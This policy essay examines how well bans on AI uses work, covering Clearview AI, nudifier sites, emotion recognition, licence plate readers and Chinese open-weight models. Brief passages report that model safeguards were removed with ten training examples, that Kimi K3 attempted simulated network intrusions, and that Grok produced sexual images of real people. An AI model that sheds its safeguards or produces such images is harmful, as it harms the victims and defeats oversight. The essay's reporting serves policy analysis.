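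Clearview AI's early customers included private companies that wanted to identify people in their security camera footage, such as the department store chain Macy's. After the New York Times exposed the business in January 2020, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, which requires companies to get a person's consent before collecting their faceprint. Clearview argued that the Act did not regulate conduct outside Illinois and that the First Amendment protected its use of public photos, according to DAIL's *ACLU v Clearview AI, Inc*, a case summary from George Washington University. The court refused to dismiss the case, holding that the Act restricted Clearview's speech no more than was necessary to protect Illinois residents' privacy, as Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Clearview and ACLU reach settlement to limit access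 to photo database* (2022) reports.

The two sides settled in May 2022. Clearview accepted a permanent, nationwide ban on giving private companies and individuals access to its gallery unless the access complies with the Illinois Act. It also may not serve any state or local agency in Illinois, including police, for five years. It paid $250,000 in legal fees and costs. The ACLU saw the deal as proof that one state's strong privacy law could protect people across the country. Clearview's lawyer called it a "huge win" that required "no changes to its current business model", according to Biometric Update's *Clearview settles biometric data privacy lawsuit with ACLU*.

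Both descriptions are fair. Clearview had already promised in 2021 to sell only to law enforcement, so it lost little immediate business in the settlement. But it could have withdrawn that promise, and a court can now punish it for breaking the injunction. Hamilton writes that Clearview's customers are now only government agencies and their contractors. If that is right, a state consent law has ended Clearview's sales to American shops without restricting any face recognition model.

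The settlement did not shrink the government market outside Illinois. Kimery (2026), in *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement*, found from the bureau's records that Clearview was running at the US Bureau of Indian Affairs months before the bureau published a notice that it planned to buy six accounts for missing-person cases. The Illinois part of the ban is due to expire in 2027.

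A second American case shows how hard it is to fine a company like this. People whose faces Clearview had scraped brought a class action, but a retired judge who mediated the talks attested that the company could not pay a judgment even in the tens of millions of dollars. The lawyers therefore negotiated a 23% stake in Clearview for the class, worth about $52 million at a January 2024 valuation. This would have given the victims a financial interest in the company's growth. The deal placed no new limits on the business, and the appeals court held that it did not have to. But in July 2026 the court threw out the settlement because it gave residents of four states five or ten times as much as other class members, whom nobody had represented when the parties divided the money.

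### Fines that Clearview has not paid

European regulators found that Clearview had broken the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, by collecting images of Europeans' faces. France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands fined it a total of nearly €100 million, according to The Star's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025), a Reuters report. The regulators also ordered it to delete the data. An investigation by the Greek newsroom Solomon (2025) and its Italian partner IrpiMedia found that Clearview had paid none of the fines by April 2025.

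That October noyb, a privacy group based in Vienna, asked Austrian prosecutors to bring criminal charges against the company and its managers. Managers can ignore a fine if their company has no assets in Europe to seize, but the threat of prison affects them personally, especially if they want to travel there.

Britain's dispute is still about whether its regulator had the power to act. In May 2022 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) fined Clearview £7.5 million and ordered it to stop collecting UK residents' data and delete what it held. DAC Beachcroft, a law firm, notes that the company has no presence in the UK and no police clients there. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that the ICO lacked jurisdiction, partly because Clearview served foreign police. On 6 October 2025 the Upper Tribunal reversed this on three of the ICO's four grounds. Its ruling matters beyond this case because it held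 that gathering and indexing faces can itself count as monitoring people's behaviour, even when somebody else does the watching. According to RPC's *US-based Clearview AI is caught by the reach of UK data protection*, the Upper Tribunal did not decide whether Clearview broke the law or whether the fine was right, and sent both questions back to the lower tribunal.

Clearview appealed, and the Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. Clearview argues in part that work for foreign governments falls outside British data protection law. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) reports the reply from Privacy International, a campaign group that joined the case, that only the governments can claim that exemption. No judgment had appeared by early December.

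Clearview also argues that an order to delete data could end its business, according to *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026). The claim is plausible, though a company has reasons to exaggerate the harm from an order it is fighting. A scraped photo rarely shows where its subject lives, so Clearview could not easily remove Britons and keep everyone else. The company could replace its model in an afternoon with one from InsightFace, but it has no such replacement for the gallery.

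Regulators have had more success against Clearview's customers than against Clearview itself, an American company mostly beyond the law's practical reach. In 2021 Sweden's data protection authority fined the country's police 2.5 million kronor for using the service.

### One person with a camera

PimEyes, a face search site that began in Poland, sells a similar service to the public. Anyone can upload a face and, for a subscription, see where else it appears online. The site tells users to search only for themselves, but they can easily upload a photo of somebody else. Vlačihová's article *60 miliard tváří* ("60 billion faces"), for the Czech news site Lupa.cz, discusses PimEyes alongside Clearview and concludes that Europe's efforts to enforce privacy rights against Clearview are not going well.

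In 2024 two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, used such a site to build I-XRAY, a system for identifying strangers. They wore Meta's camera glasses, which look much like ordinary glasses, and streamed the video to a computer. Their program picked out faces and ran them through PimEyes. A language model then read the pages PimEyes returned and worked out a likely name, which the program looked up on people-search sites to find a home address and phone number. The results appeared on the students' phones while they were still talking to the stranger. The students did not release I-XRAY, and they published instructions for removing oneself from the sites it used.

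The students assembled all this from products already on sale, and they paid for access to the gallery of face images. Their instructions for opting out also suggest that a rule could work if it applied to the search sites. A person can ask PimEyes and a handful of people-search sites to remove their data, and a legislature can make the sites comply, but nobody can ask every owner of camera glasses not to film them. If the sites closed, I-XRAY would stop working on most strangers, even though the glasses and the language model would work as well as before.

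*Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition* (Kimery, 2026) reports that Clearview has since built a prototype that would likewise follow a face search with automated research on the person's background and associates.

### Europe's ban on scraping

The EU's AI Act applies this logic directly to face recognition databases. Since February 2025 it has prohibited AI systems that create or expand them by untargeted scraping of images from the internet or security cameras. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) lists this among the uses that the Act prohibits as unacceptable risks. A European company may still download ArcFace and, with proper consent, use it to open doors for its own staff, but it may not scrape the faces of everyone it can find online. Unlike the Act's ban on live identification by police, this ban has no exceptions for serious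 crimes.

A gallery, the collection of face images that a search runs against, is a better target for enforcement than a single search. Building a large one takes months of crawling that website operators can notice, and the owner then has to advertise it to make money. The maximum fine under the EU AI Act is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The ban has two weaknesses. Clearview's gallery already exists in the United States, and a larger fine is no easier to collect than the ones it has ignored. The ban also covers only "untargeted" scraping, which leaves room for small collections. Someone looking for a particular person could copy 300 named staff photos from one employer's website, and free software works well on a gallery of that size. The ban can probably keep a company like Clearview from starting up in Europe, but it will do much less to protect people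 from stalkers who already know where they work.

### When a ban deters

The economist Gary Becker described in 1968 how a rational offender would decide whether to break a law. Let *G* be the gain from the violation and *F* the penalty, both in money, and let *q* be the chance that the authorities detect the violation. The law deters the offender when *qF* > *G*. The table applies this to three people who might break a ban on face recognition, using invented numbers.

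| Who breaks the ban | Gain | Chance of detection | Penalty | Expected penalty | Deterred? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police department, one search | $2,000 | 5% | $100,000 | $5,000 | Yes |
| Retail chain, one year of use | $300,000 | 30% | $5 million | $1.5 million | Yes |
| Anonymous individual, one search | $50 | 0.01% | $10,000 | $1 | No |

The police result depends on who is penalized. The department faces the lawsuit and the bad publicity, but an officer decides whether to send the email. If the department never disciplines anyone, the officer's own penalty is close to zero, and almost any gain exceeds it. San Francisco's record is consistent with this explanation.

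The size of the penalty is the main deterrent for the retailer. If thousands of customers can each sue, as in Illinois, the chain could realistically face a penalty in the millions. With a flat fine of $5,000, the expected penalty would fall to $1,500, which the chain would treat as a small business expense.

Punishment alone would deter the individual only if the penalty for a single search exceeded $500,000, which no court is likely to impose. But lawmakers can also raise the cost of getting the tools and data needed to break the law. If that cost is *C*, the condition for deterrence becomes *qF* + *C* > *G*. Suppose the search sites have closed and the individual would have to spend $200 of time and money collecting faces. The expected penalty and the cost of collection now total $201, so a search that gains the individual $50 is no longer worth it, even though the chance of getting caught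 has not changed. Someone who values the search at $5,000 would still go ahead. Requiring search sites to verify their customers and keep records would also raise *q*.

Deterrence also depends on whether regulators can collect the penalty. European regulators know exactly who Clearview is and what it did, but so far they have collected nothing from the company. Deterrence further assumes that offenders weigh the likely penalty against the gain, which people acting in a rage or expecting to die often do not.

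### Do general models need anything like a gallery?

Penalties do little against an anonymous person with an open-weight language model, so the effect of a prohibition depends largely on *C*, the cost of whatever else that person needs. One possible need is computing power. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Stored at four bits each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, more than 5,000 times the size of an ArcFace model and enough to fill the memory of over 40 high-end gaming cards. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) concludes that such hardware requirements concentrate the risk of misuse of frontier models among well-resourced groups. Z.AI, which produced the framework with the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI, releases large open-weight models and so has an interest in this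 conclusion, but the memory figures support it.

However, a government can rely on the cost of computing only temporarily. Anyone can rent computing power by the hour, unlike a gallery, and the amount needed for a given ability keeps falling. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an estimate that the cost of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold in the two years to October 2024. Free tools already let people run smaller models on home computers.

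The safeguards built into a model are an even weaker barrier. Researchers cited by Gomes removed them from a commercial model with ten training examples, for less than 20 cents. Tse and colleagues point out that one skilled team can strip the safeguards from a model and publish the altered copy for ordinary users to download.

Enforcing a prohibition through hosting companies is more promising, because most people who use a very large open-weight model pay a company to run it for them. That company can check who its customers are and refuse some of them, much as PimEyes could. This works against careless users, but a careful one can rent bare servers, perhaps in another country, from a firm that sees only encrypted traffic.

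For an AI model, the closest equivalent to a face recognition system's gallery of known faces is specialist data. Tse and colleagues report that a model resists later attempts to teach it dangerous skills far better when developers remove hazardous material from the training data than when they patch the model after training. The filtered model is a little like face recognition software without a gallery. A user can still supply the missing documents, just as they could supply the faces, so filtering helps only if those documents are hard to find. It also depends on developers choosing to filter before release, since nobody can do it afterwards.

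Whether a user needs more than the download also depends on the harm. Making a sexual image of a real person takes only the software and a photo. Breaking into a company's network takes more skill. In July 2026 the British and American governments' AI testing institutes measured the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, an open-weight model, and *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) summarises the results. In a simulated attack on a weakly defended corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts. The best closed models did so in six or seven. On a separate test of 41 recent flaws in browser software, K3 never gained full control of the program, while the most capable closed models did so about half the time.

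A one-in-ten success rate is not low for software that can easily try again. An attacker may therefore already need only a downloaded model and a rented server to cause this kind of harm to a badly protected target. The evidence is limited because real networks have defenders who react, but K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. Weak targets are still scarce, and defenders can patch them without knowing who the attacker is.

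Making a biological weapon requires physical materials and laboratory skill as well as advice. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can check orders for dangerous sequences, and these checks will become more important if AI models get better at helping novices with laboratory work. Banning the use of AI to make such weapons would add little, because mass murder is already illegal everywhere and a fine would rarely deter the people who attempt it.

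### The 2026 dispute over Chinese models

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the American developer Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. It could do this because the models ran on computers it controlled.

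Kimi K3 was released the following month, and nobody can switch it off. On 22 July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that Moonshot had built it by distilling an Anthropic model, which means training K3 on that model's answers. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said sanctions were possible. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026), an opinion piece against bans on open models, explains why such measures could not stop Americans from downloading the model. The main trade blacklist restricts what Americans may export to a listed company, not whether they may download its files. A ban under emergency economic powers would conflict with an exemption for informational materials, which courts used to block parts of the government's 2020 action against TikTok. Restrictions on purchases and services have a stronger legal basis.

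Stout proposes that American AI companies police access to their models, because they can see the fake accounts and unusual query patterns that distillation requires. That might slow the development of the next model like K3, but it would do nothing about people who already have K3.

By autumn, some politicians had turned to restricting users. On 20 November the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' adoption of Chinese open-weight models, citing Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among its examples. The chairs called the trend a security risk and recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, as The Record reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). They also want the United States to develop its own open models.

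This proposal closely resembles a city's ban on police face recognition. Contractors sign agreements, submit to audits and fear losing the government's business, so both the chance of detection and the penalty could be substantial. The proposal would suit a risk in which the user is also the victim, such as a hidden flaw in software that runs a power station. It would not hinder a criminal who uses K3 to attack the same power station, so it can't be justified as a response to misuse.

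Even contractors may be hard to check. Developers routinely adapt open-weight models and release them under new names, and the methods for tracing a derivative to its source are still unreliable. A contractor could buy a coding tool without knowing which model it uses. Gomes cites a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. This suggests that a contractor's promise to comply would need checking. But the survey is weak evidence of how much use a ban prevents, because it counts an organisation with one disobedient employee the same as one with thousands.

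Gomes also argues that restricting open-weight models without offering an alternative pushes people towards tools and suppliers that nobody supervises. This objection is stronger against a general ban than against a rule for contractors, who could switch to an American model and pass some of the cost to the government. Companies have adopted the Chinese models because they are cheap and easy to adapt, so switching could still be expensive.

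The chairs warn that removing these models later would take years, which is an argument for deciding early. San Francisco's police were not using face recognition when the city banned it, but many American companies already use Chinese models, and those that do federal work would have to replace them in that work.

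## How have use bans worked for other AI capabilities?

Bans on other uses of AI have so far had similar results to the face recognition bans. Three American city councils have voted against licence plate readers since October 2026, and two of those cities have already turned the cameras off. But most websites that digitally undress women in photographs stayed open on the day the European Union banned them. The EU has also banned software that infers emotions at work and in schools. That ban should be easier to enforce, because employers and schools are easy to find, but nobody seems to have measured whether they comply.

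### Sexual images of real people

A nudifier is software that turns an ordinary photo of a clothed person into a realistic nude or pornographic image. Nudifier bans are the closest test so far of banning a use when the models are free. A user needs only the software and a photo of the victim, which she may have posted herself. The cost of tools and data therefore deters almost nobody, so a ban has to rely on detection and punishment.

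The American Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, whether the image is real or made with AI. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act does not ban making such an image and keeping it, or offering software that can make one.

Britain has gone further in restricting users. Since February 2026, it has been a crime there to create such an image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to, even if nobody publishes it. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) reports that Britain also has a 48-hour removal rule. The Next Web's *The EU is banning nudify apps* reported that in July 2026 the government was planning to ban the tools as well by the end of the year.

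In the United States, action against the tools has come mainly from states and cities. San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 popular nudifier sites in August 2024. By June 2025, according to his office, ten of the sites were offline or inaccessible in California. That is a better result than most regulators have had against Clearview, though if a site only blocks users in California, people in other states can still use it to make fake nude images of Californians. A California law that took effect in January 2026 also exposes companies to lawsuits if they knowingly keep supplying services to such a site.

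### The EU's ban on the tools

The EU has banned sexual deepfake tools themselves. The European Commission did not include the ban in the AI Act amendments it proposed in November 2025. National governments and the European Parliament each added a version during the negotiations, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, an analysis by the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas. The ban came after users of Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, had made countless sexual images of real people, including children, at the start of 2026 (Köver, 2026, *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*), much as the American bans on police face recognition came after George Floyd's murder.

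Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has prohibited AI systems that produce realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in a sexual act, without explicit consent. It also prohibits systems that produce child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is the same as for scraping faces.

According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026), the EU ban binds companies that market a system for nudification, companies that market one without reasonable safety measures, and deployers (those who use a system). It therefore covers general chatbots and image generators as well as dedicated nudifiers. A company may still sell a general image generator if it builds in adequate safeguards, such as safe prompt design and abuse detection (Kitson, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026). This makes the rule partly a product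 standard. A regulator can test whether an image generator will produce fake nudes of real people before anyone has used it to do so, whereas a law against publishing such images applies only once there is a victim.

The ban mostly does not cover private individuals, because the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes. A teenager who uses AI to make a fake nude image of a classmate is instead subject to national criminal law.

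Open models posed a harder problem for the drafters. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin group that studies automated decisions, warned that making developers liable for every misuse of a model they had released would stifle research and leave the market to a few large companies. Köver describes a compromise in which anyone who deliberately modifies an open model, for example by removing its safeguards, becomes responsible for the result as if it were a new system. This is fair to the original developer, but it shifts liability from an identifiable company to someone who may be anonymous.

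### What the ban has changed so far

*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) found that nine of the ten most visited nudifier sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the morning the ban took effect. The sites had received more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, including 6.3 million from the EU. The one that seemed to have closed was governed by Estonian law, according to *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026). One site is weak evidence, but its apparent closure is what we would expect if a ban works mainly on operators within its own territory.

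The count shows that most of the big sites did not comply in advance, although they had known the deadline since July. Their main response to the law seems to be a checkbox or pop-up asking users to confirm that they have the person's consent. The count does not yet measure enforcement, because regulators had had no time to act.

To avoid harming anyone, Mantzarlis also tested ten sites with a photorealistic picture of a woman who does not exist. None of the sites rejected the picture because of its content. Eight began undressing it without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. The test does not prove that the sites broke the law, because the law protects only identifiable people and a site could in theory screen out real victims, though it is hard to see how a site that relies on a checkbox would do so. Mantzarlis suggests giving regulators full access to how the sites process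 photos, or a legal way to test them with real images that people have donated.

At least two of the sites send users' photos to a model they label as Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Alibaba can't recall the copies it has released, but the sites' other suppliers could stop serving them. Mantzarlis found that the sites relied on mainstream companies, including Google and the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, and that Meta was running ads for the platform behind one of the sites. AlgorithmWatch's *Sexualized images on X* notes that Meta already blocks searches for terms such as "nudify" and has sued one provider for advertising on its platforms.

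Traffic to nudifier sites suggests that most people who want nudified images use a website instead of running a model at home, though nobody can count the home users. If so, closing the sites would protect many victims even if the models stayed freely available, much as closing PimEyes would stop most casual face searches. But a new nudifier site is far easier to set up than a new PimEyes because it needs no collection of faces.

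An experiment by the European nonprofit AI Forensics shows how quickly users find a substitute. According to The Next Web, the nonprofit's researchers put an image-editing tool on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, that logged requests without producing any images. They never advertised it for adult use, but it received more than a thousand requests in a week. Nearly three quarters were sexual, and 83% of those asked it to undress the person in a photo. Women made up 95% of the targets, and almost 7% of the sexual requests targeted a child.

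AI Forensics also tested popular image-editing tools that users had uploaded to Hugging Face. Seven of the top nine undressed a woman when given a plain six-word request. Only 3% of the tools it audited moderated their output, although Hugging Face's own rules forbid sexual images made without consent. Defenders of open-source software reply that a repository is not a nudifier service and that the same logic would make any cloud company responsible for what its customers do. This argument is good for model files that people download and run elsewhere, but weaker for the tools AI Forensics tested, which Hugging Face hosts on its own cloud service and can switch off.

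Regulators have started with large companies. NewsIreland.EU reports that the Commission has sent Apple, Google and Meta formal requests for information on how they prevent the spread of nudifiers. The app stores may be the easier part of the problem. Offlimits (2025), a Dutch organisation against online abuse, found no apps specifically for making nude images in the Apple and Google stores in November 2025, but Google searches led immediately to lists of nudifier websites.

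National authorities are responsible for the sites themselves, because they supervise the AI Act's prohibitions. Germany's network regulator took on this role only in the summer of 2026, according to Köver. A week before the ban took effect, the Austrian Green party complained that three member states still lacked the basis for enforcement (Grüne, 2026). Lena Schilling, an Austrian Green member of the European Parliament who has been a target of deepfakes, compared an unenforced ban to "a speed limit without speed cameras". Austria was one of the three states and had not yet named an authority, more than 15 months after the deadline.

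In October 2025, Italy's data protection authority temporarily barred Clothoff, a well-known nudifier, from processing Italian users' data, according to MLex's *Clothoff fake nudity AI tool banned from using Italian users' personal data* (2025). This earlier order doesn't settle whether enforcement will work, because Mantzarlis's count doesn't show whether Clothoff was obeying it. He withheld the names of the sites he could still open from Italy.

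Search engines can continue to list sexual deepfake pages even after authorities seize the websites that hosted them. Shultz and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50 members, 46 of them women, in or associated with sexual deepfakes. Their headline figure of one in six women members is easy to misread, because only eight members appeared in manipulated images that were still online. Another 22 had pages that linked their name or portrait to a nudifier. For 26 members, search engines still listed pages from websites that had since disappeared, in some cases because authorities had seized them. Shultz and colleagues want search engines to remove every result for a seized site automatically, and want hosts, payment companies and domain registrars to be required to check whom they serve.

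### Emotion recognition at work and in schools

The EU's ban on emotion recognition has been in force since 2 February 2025. The AI Act forbids companies to sell or use AI that infers people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban applies only to systems that work from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. The drafters argued that the software is unreliable and that employees and students are in a weak position to refuse it.

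Two days later, the Commission published guidelines with examples of what is and isn't banned. A call centre may use voice analysis to track anger in its customers but not in its staff. Software that detects tiredness in a pilot or driver is legal, because the Act treats fatigue as a physical state rather than an emotion. Analysing the mood of a typed message is also legal, because the text is not biometric data. The guidelines also say that employers cannot use the medical exception to monitor staff for stress or burnout.

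The ban binds employers, schools and their suppliers. They are about as visible as a police department, and the people they monitor are in the same building and can complain to a union or works council. But the software is as easy to get as a nudifier. DeepFace, a free library that runs on a laptop, labels a face as happy, sad, angry or afraid, and employers already have webcams pointed at their staff. Legal uses, such as a shop analysing its customers' expressions, also sustain a commercial market. The Act classes such uses as high-risk, but the 2026 amendments that banned nudifiers also postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as the law firm Cooley notes.

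The ban on emotion recognition by employers is unusually informative because it applies to visible users who don't need a scarce database of identified faces. Police face recognition bans apply to users who are visible and do need such a database, so their record cannot show which of the two matters more. If employers obey the emotion recognition ban, visibility alone may be enough for a use ban to work.

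There is little evidence on whether the ban on emotion recognition has worked. Authorities have been able to impose fines since August 2025, and none appears to have announced one for emotion recognition. Employers may be complying, or nobody may be checking, and for much of the period some countries had no authority to check. It would also be hard to attribute a fall in use to the ban, because some suppliers had already pulled back. Microsoft, for example, announced in 2022 that it would remove emotion inference from its face analysis service.

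The best known European fine for emotion recognition predates the AI Act. In 2022, Hungary's data protection authority fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints (about €650,000 at the time) under the GDPR for using AI to analyse recordings of customer service calls and rank customers by how upset they sounded. The GDPR, a general privacy law, covered a use that the AI Act's ban would not, because the ban does not extend to customers' emotions.

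### Licence plate readers

An automated licence plate reader photographs passing vehicles, converts the plates to text and stores the time and place, so that police can later look up where a car has been. In 2026 American cities began to ban the readers through ordinances that, like San Francisco's ban on face recognition, bind the city's own agencies.

Tempe, Arizona, voted six to one on 15 October to bar city agencies from obtaining or using plate readers, or querying anyone else's, according to The State Press' *Tempe passes Arizona's first ALPR ban, citing privacy concerns* (2026). The ban on queries would forbid the kind of help that Austin's police asked Leander for. However, the sponsor won over some colleagues by widening the exceptions. Other cities may still give Tempe plate data it has not requested, and the ban exempts joint investigations, search warrants and subpoenas. The ACLU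 of Arizona supported the ordinance but called the wording on subpoenas too vague. The chair of the county's Libertarian Party wanted the police to report publicly every time they use an exception, and San Francisco's experience suggests that this is sensible.

Tempe's police have kept plenty of other technology. In September the city approved a five-year deal with the police supplier Axon that includes body cameras, operations centre software and new patrol car cameras (Adams, 2026, *Tempe approves multi-million dollar deal to consolidate police technology agreements*). The city says the car cameras will not read plates, but Axon sells plate reading as a feature of the same model. The ban therefore depends partly on the police leaving that feature off, just as San Francisco's ban depends partly on the police not using the face recognition built into phones.

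In September, New Bedford, Massachusetts, passed a temporary ordinance that kept its Flock license plate cameras shut down. One councillor, Shane Burgo, said then that he wanted regulation rather than a permanent ban (Lennon, 2026, *City Council passes temporary ordinance continuing Flock shutdown*). Two months later, the council passed a permanent ban and overrode the mayor's veto by eight votes to three (Focal News, 2026, *New Bedford City Council Overrides Mayor's Veto, Bans Flock License Plate Cameras*). Virginia had earlier moved in the opposite direction on face recognition, from a ban to permission within a year.

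A ban on the city's use of plate readers is still undecided in Providence, Rhode Island. The council voted nine to three for it on 3 December, but the mayor, Brett Smiley, promised a veto, and an override needs ten votes, according to News Radio 920 AM's *Mayor Promises Veto Of Council Ban Of Automated Reading Cameras* (2026). Ahlquist (2026), in *Providence residents debate ALPRs at Council meeting*, reports that the ordinance would not affect the roughly 100 readers that the State Police operate in the city. A student report presented at the hearing put the number of Flock cameras there at 68, so the ban would probably leave more readers in place than it removed.

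All three cities had bought their cameras from Flock Safety, which lets police forces search one another's data. The company's handling of that data was a major reason councils turned against it. At the Providence hearing, the council president, Rachel Miller, presented findings by Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon. Flock had told police customers that it had no relationship with the Department of Homeland Security, but in 2025 it ran a pilot that gave three of the department's agencies access. Customs and Border Protection made about 200 searches and Homeland Security Investigations about 175. Flock blamed the false assurance on internal miscommunication. Wyden also found that police could easily get around filters meant to stop them from searching other states' data in immigration or abortion cases.

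Data sharing also caused trouble for the face recognition bans, but there city officers got results by using another agency's access. In Providence, the worry is that the city's data reaches agencies it cannot control. Neither a rule about how its own police use the cameras nor a promise from the vendor would solve this. If the city stops collecting the data, outsiders have nothing new to search. Police witnesses suggested changing vendors instead, which would address the complaints about Flock's honesty but leave another company holding the records.

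Smiley says the cameras helped police find a stabbing suspect within hours, and also helped with missing children, fatal hit-and-runs and the shooting at Brown University, according to Focal News' *Providence City Council Bans Flock Cameras* (2026). These cases show that the cameras can be useful, but not how many of the cases police would have solved without them.

It is too early to say whether police will obey these bans. Tempe had already decided in August to remove its cameras, and New Bedford's had been off since that month under a contract that later expired. Both councils made it harder to bring back cameras their cities had already given up, much as San Francisco banned software its police were not using. Providence's police still use their cameras, so a ban there would be a harder test of whether police comply.

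### Prohibitions in twenty jurisdictions

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers laws, guidance, strategies and bills from nineteen countries or territories and the EU, all published by 30 July 2026. Among the provisions relevant to general-purpose AI, it counts 127 prohibitions, of which 90 prohibit a use, 24 prohibit a capability whatever its use, and 13 prohibit a harmful result.

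Capability prohibitions make up 24 of the 127 prohibitions, or about one in five. They are much weaker, as only a fifth are in binding law, compared with about half of the use prohibitions. Ten of the 24 come from the United Arab Emirates. None of the 127 prohibitions defines a level of capability at which it takes effect. Only one concerns help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none concerns offensive hacking.

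Schwab and colleagues found that prohibitions were most common where legislators could build on existing criminal law or online safety rules. They did not measure whether most of the prohibitions cover conduct that was already illegal.

Fifty-six percent of the provisions name no way of detecting violations. The rest usually rely on the regulated party to monitor itself, and only about eight of the 127 prohibitions identify an outside monitor. Absolute bans are the most likely to omit a detection method, with 27 of the 39 naming none. Similarly, no agency is responsible for checking compliance with San Francisco's ordinance. But a rule can be enforced even if its text names no detection method. A murder statute, for example, does not name one because the police already have the job.

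The sample and method limit what these figures can show. Schwab and colleagues chose jurisdictions that host no developer of frontier AI, which excludes the United States and China, and selected for regional spread and languages the team could read. They warn against generalising from the results. They also left out defence and national security, which may include some rules on weapons. Their method creates roughly one record per section of a document, so a government that spreads one ban over three sections can appear to prohibit more than one that puts it in a single section. Most importantly, they coded what the documents require and not what happened afterwards, so the study cannot show whether any of the 127 prohibitions reduced the conduct it forbids, or whether use prohibitions work better than capability prohibitions.

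### Comparing the cases

The table compares the cases on three features that affect how well a ban can work. The ratings are judgments rather than measurements. "Scarce" means a user needs something a government can realistically keep from them.

| Case | Can a government find the user? | Are the necessary parts scarce? | Can the harm be undone? | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition by city police | Yes | Yes, the gallery | Partly, through release and compensation | About 25 known or alleged breaches in two cities |
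| Face searches by individuals | Rarely | Yes, the search sites | Not once a stalker has an address | Little enforcement against users |
| Nudifier websites | Sometimes, but many are abroad | No | Rarely, because copies persist | Nine of the top ten open on the first day of the EU ban |
| Nudifiers run at home | Rarely, unless the user publishes | No | Rarely | Unmeasured |
| Emotion recognition at work and in schools | Yes | No | Partly, if an employer or school reverses its decision | No known fines, compliance unmeasured |
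| Licence plate readers run by cities | Yes | Yes, the camera network and its records | Partly, since a city can delete its records but not others' copies | Cameras off in Tempe and New Bedford, Providence undecided |

Slow enforcement hurts victims more when the harm can't be reversed, though reversibility has no obvious effect on whether people obey a ban. If Tempe's police break the plate reader ban, the city can discipline them and delete the data they collected. But the nudifier sites will get about 75 million more visits from the EU if European regulators take a year to close them and traffic stays at October's level.

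## What do local bans do to companies that sell everywhere?

Companies that sell face recognition nationwide usually respond to a strict local law by switching the feature off there. Amazon's Ring doorbell cameras can recognise visitors in most of the United States, but not in Illinois, Texas or Portland, Oregon. A company can also change the product for everyone, withdraw it everywhere, or carry on and accept the legal risk. Facebook has tried all four. The cheapest response depends mostly on whether the company can treat one place differently from the rest. Developers of frontier AI can vary access to a model by place but not its training, so one state's rule on training could affect users across the country.

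### Ring's doorbell cameras

Ring launched Familiar Faces in the United States on 9 December 2025. Owners who turn it on can name up to 50 people and receive alerts such as "Mom at Front Door", according to Ring's *Introducing Familiar Faces* (2025). This is identification with a very small gallery. To check whether a visitor is one of the named people, Amazon has to make a template of every face that comes close enough to the camera, including those of postal workers and children selling cookies. An unnamed face stays in the library until the camera has gone 30 days without recognising it.

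Ring's support page for Familiar Faces lists Illinois, Texas, Portland and Quebec as places where the feature is unavailable "due to specific legislation". The three American laws have little in common.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008) requires a company, before it scans someone's face, to tell them in writing that it is collecting the scan, for what purpose and for how long, and to get a signed release. An electronic signature counts, but a company can't get one from a courier before its doorbell camera scans the courier's face. People can sue a company that violates their rights under the act for $1,000 each, or $5,000 if the company acted recklessly or intentionally.

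Texas also requires notice and consent before a company captures face geometry for a commercial purpose, but the consent need not be in writing. Only the state can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, according to the Texas Attorney General's *Texas Capture Or Use Of Biometric Identifier Act*. Since January 2026, the Texas Legislature's *Capture or Use of Biometric Identifier* has exempted AI systems whose purpose is to prevent or detect crime. Ring still excludes Texas despite this exemption, perhaps because telling an owner that a relative has arrived is hard to describe as crime prevention.

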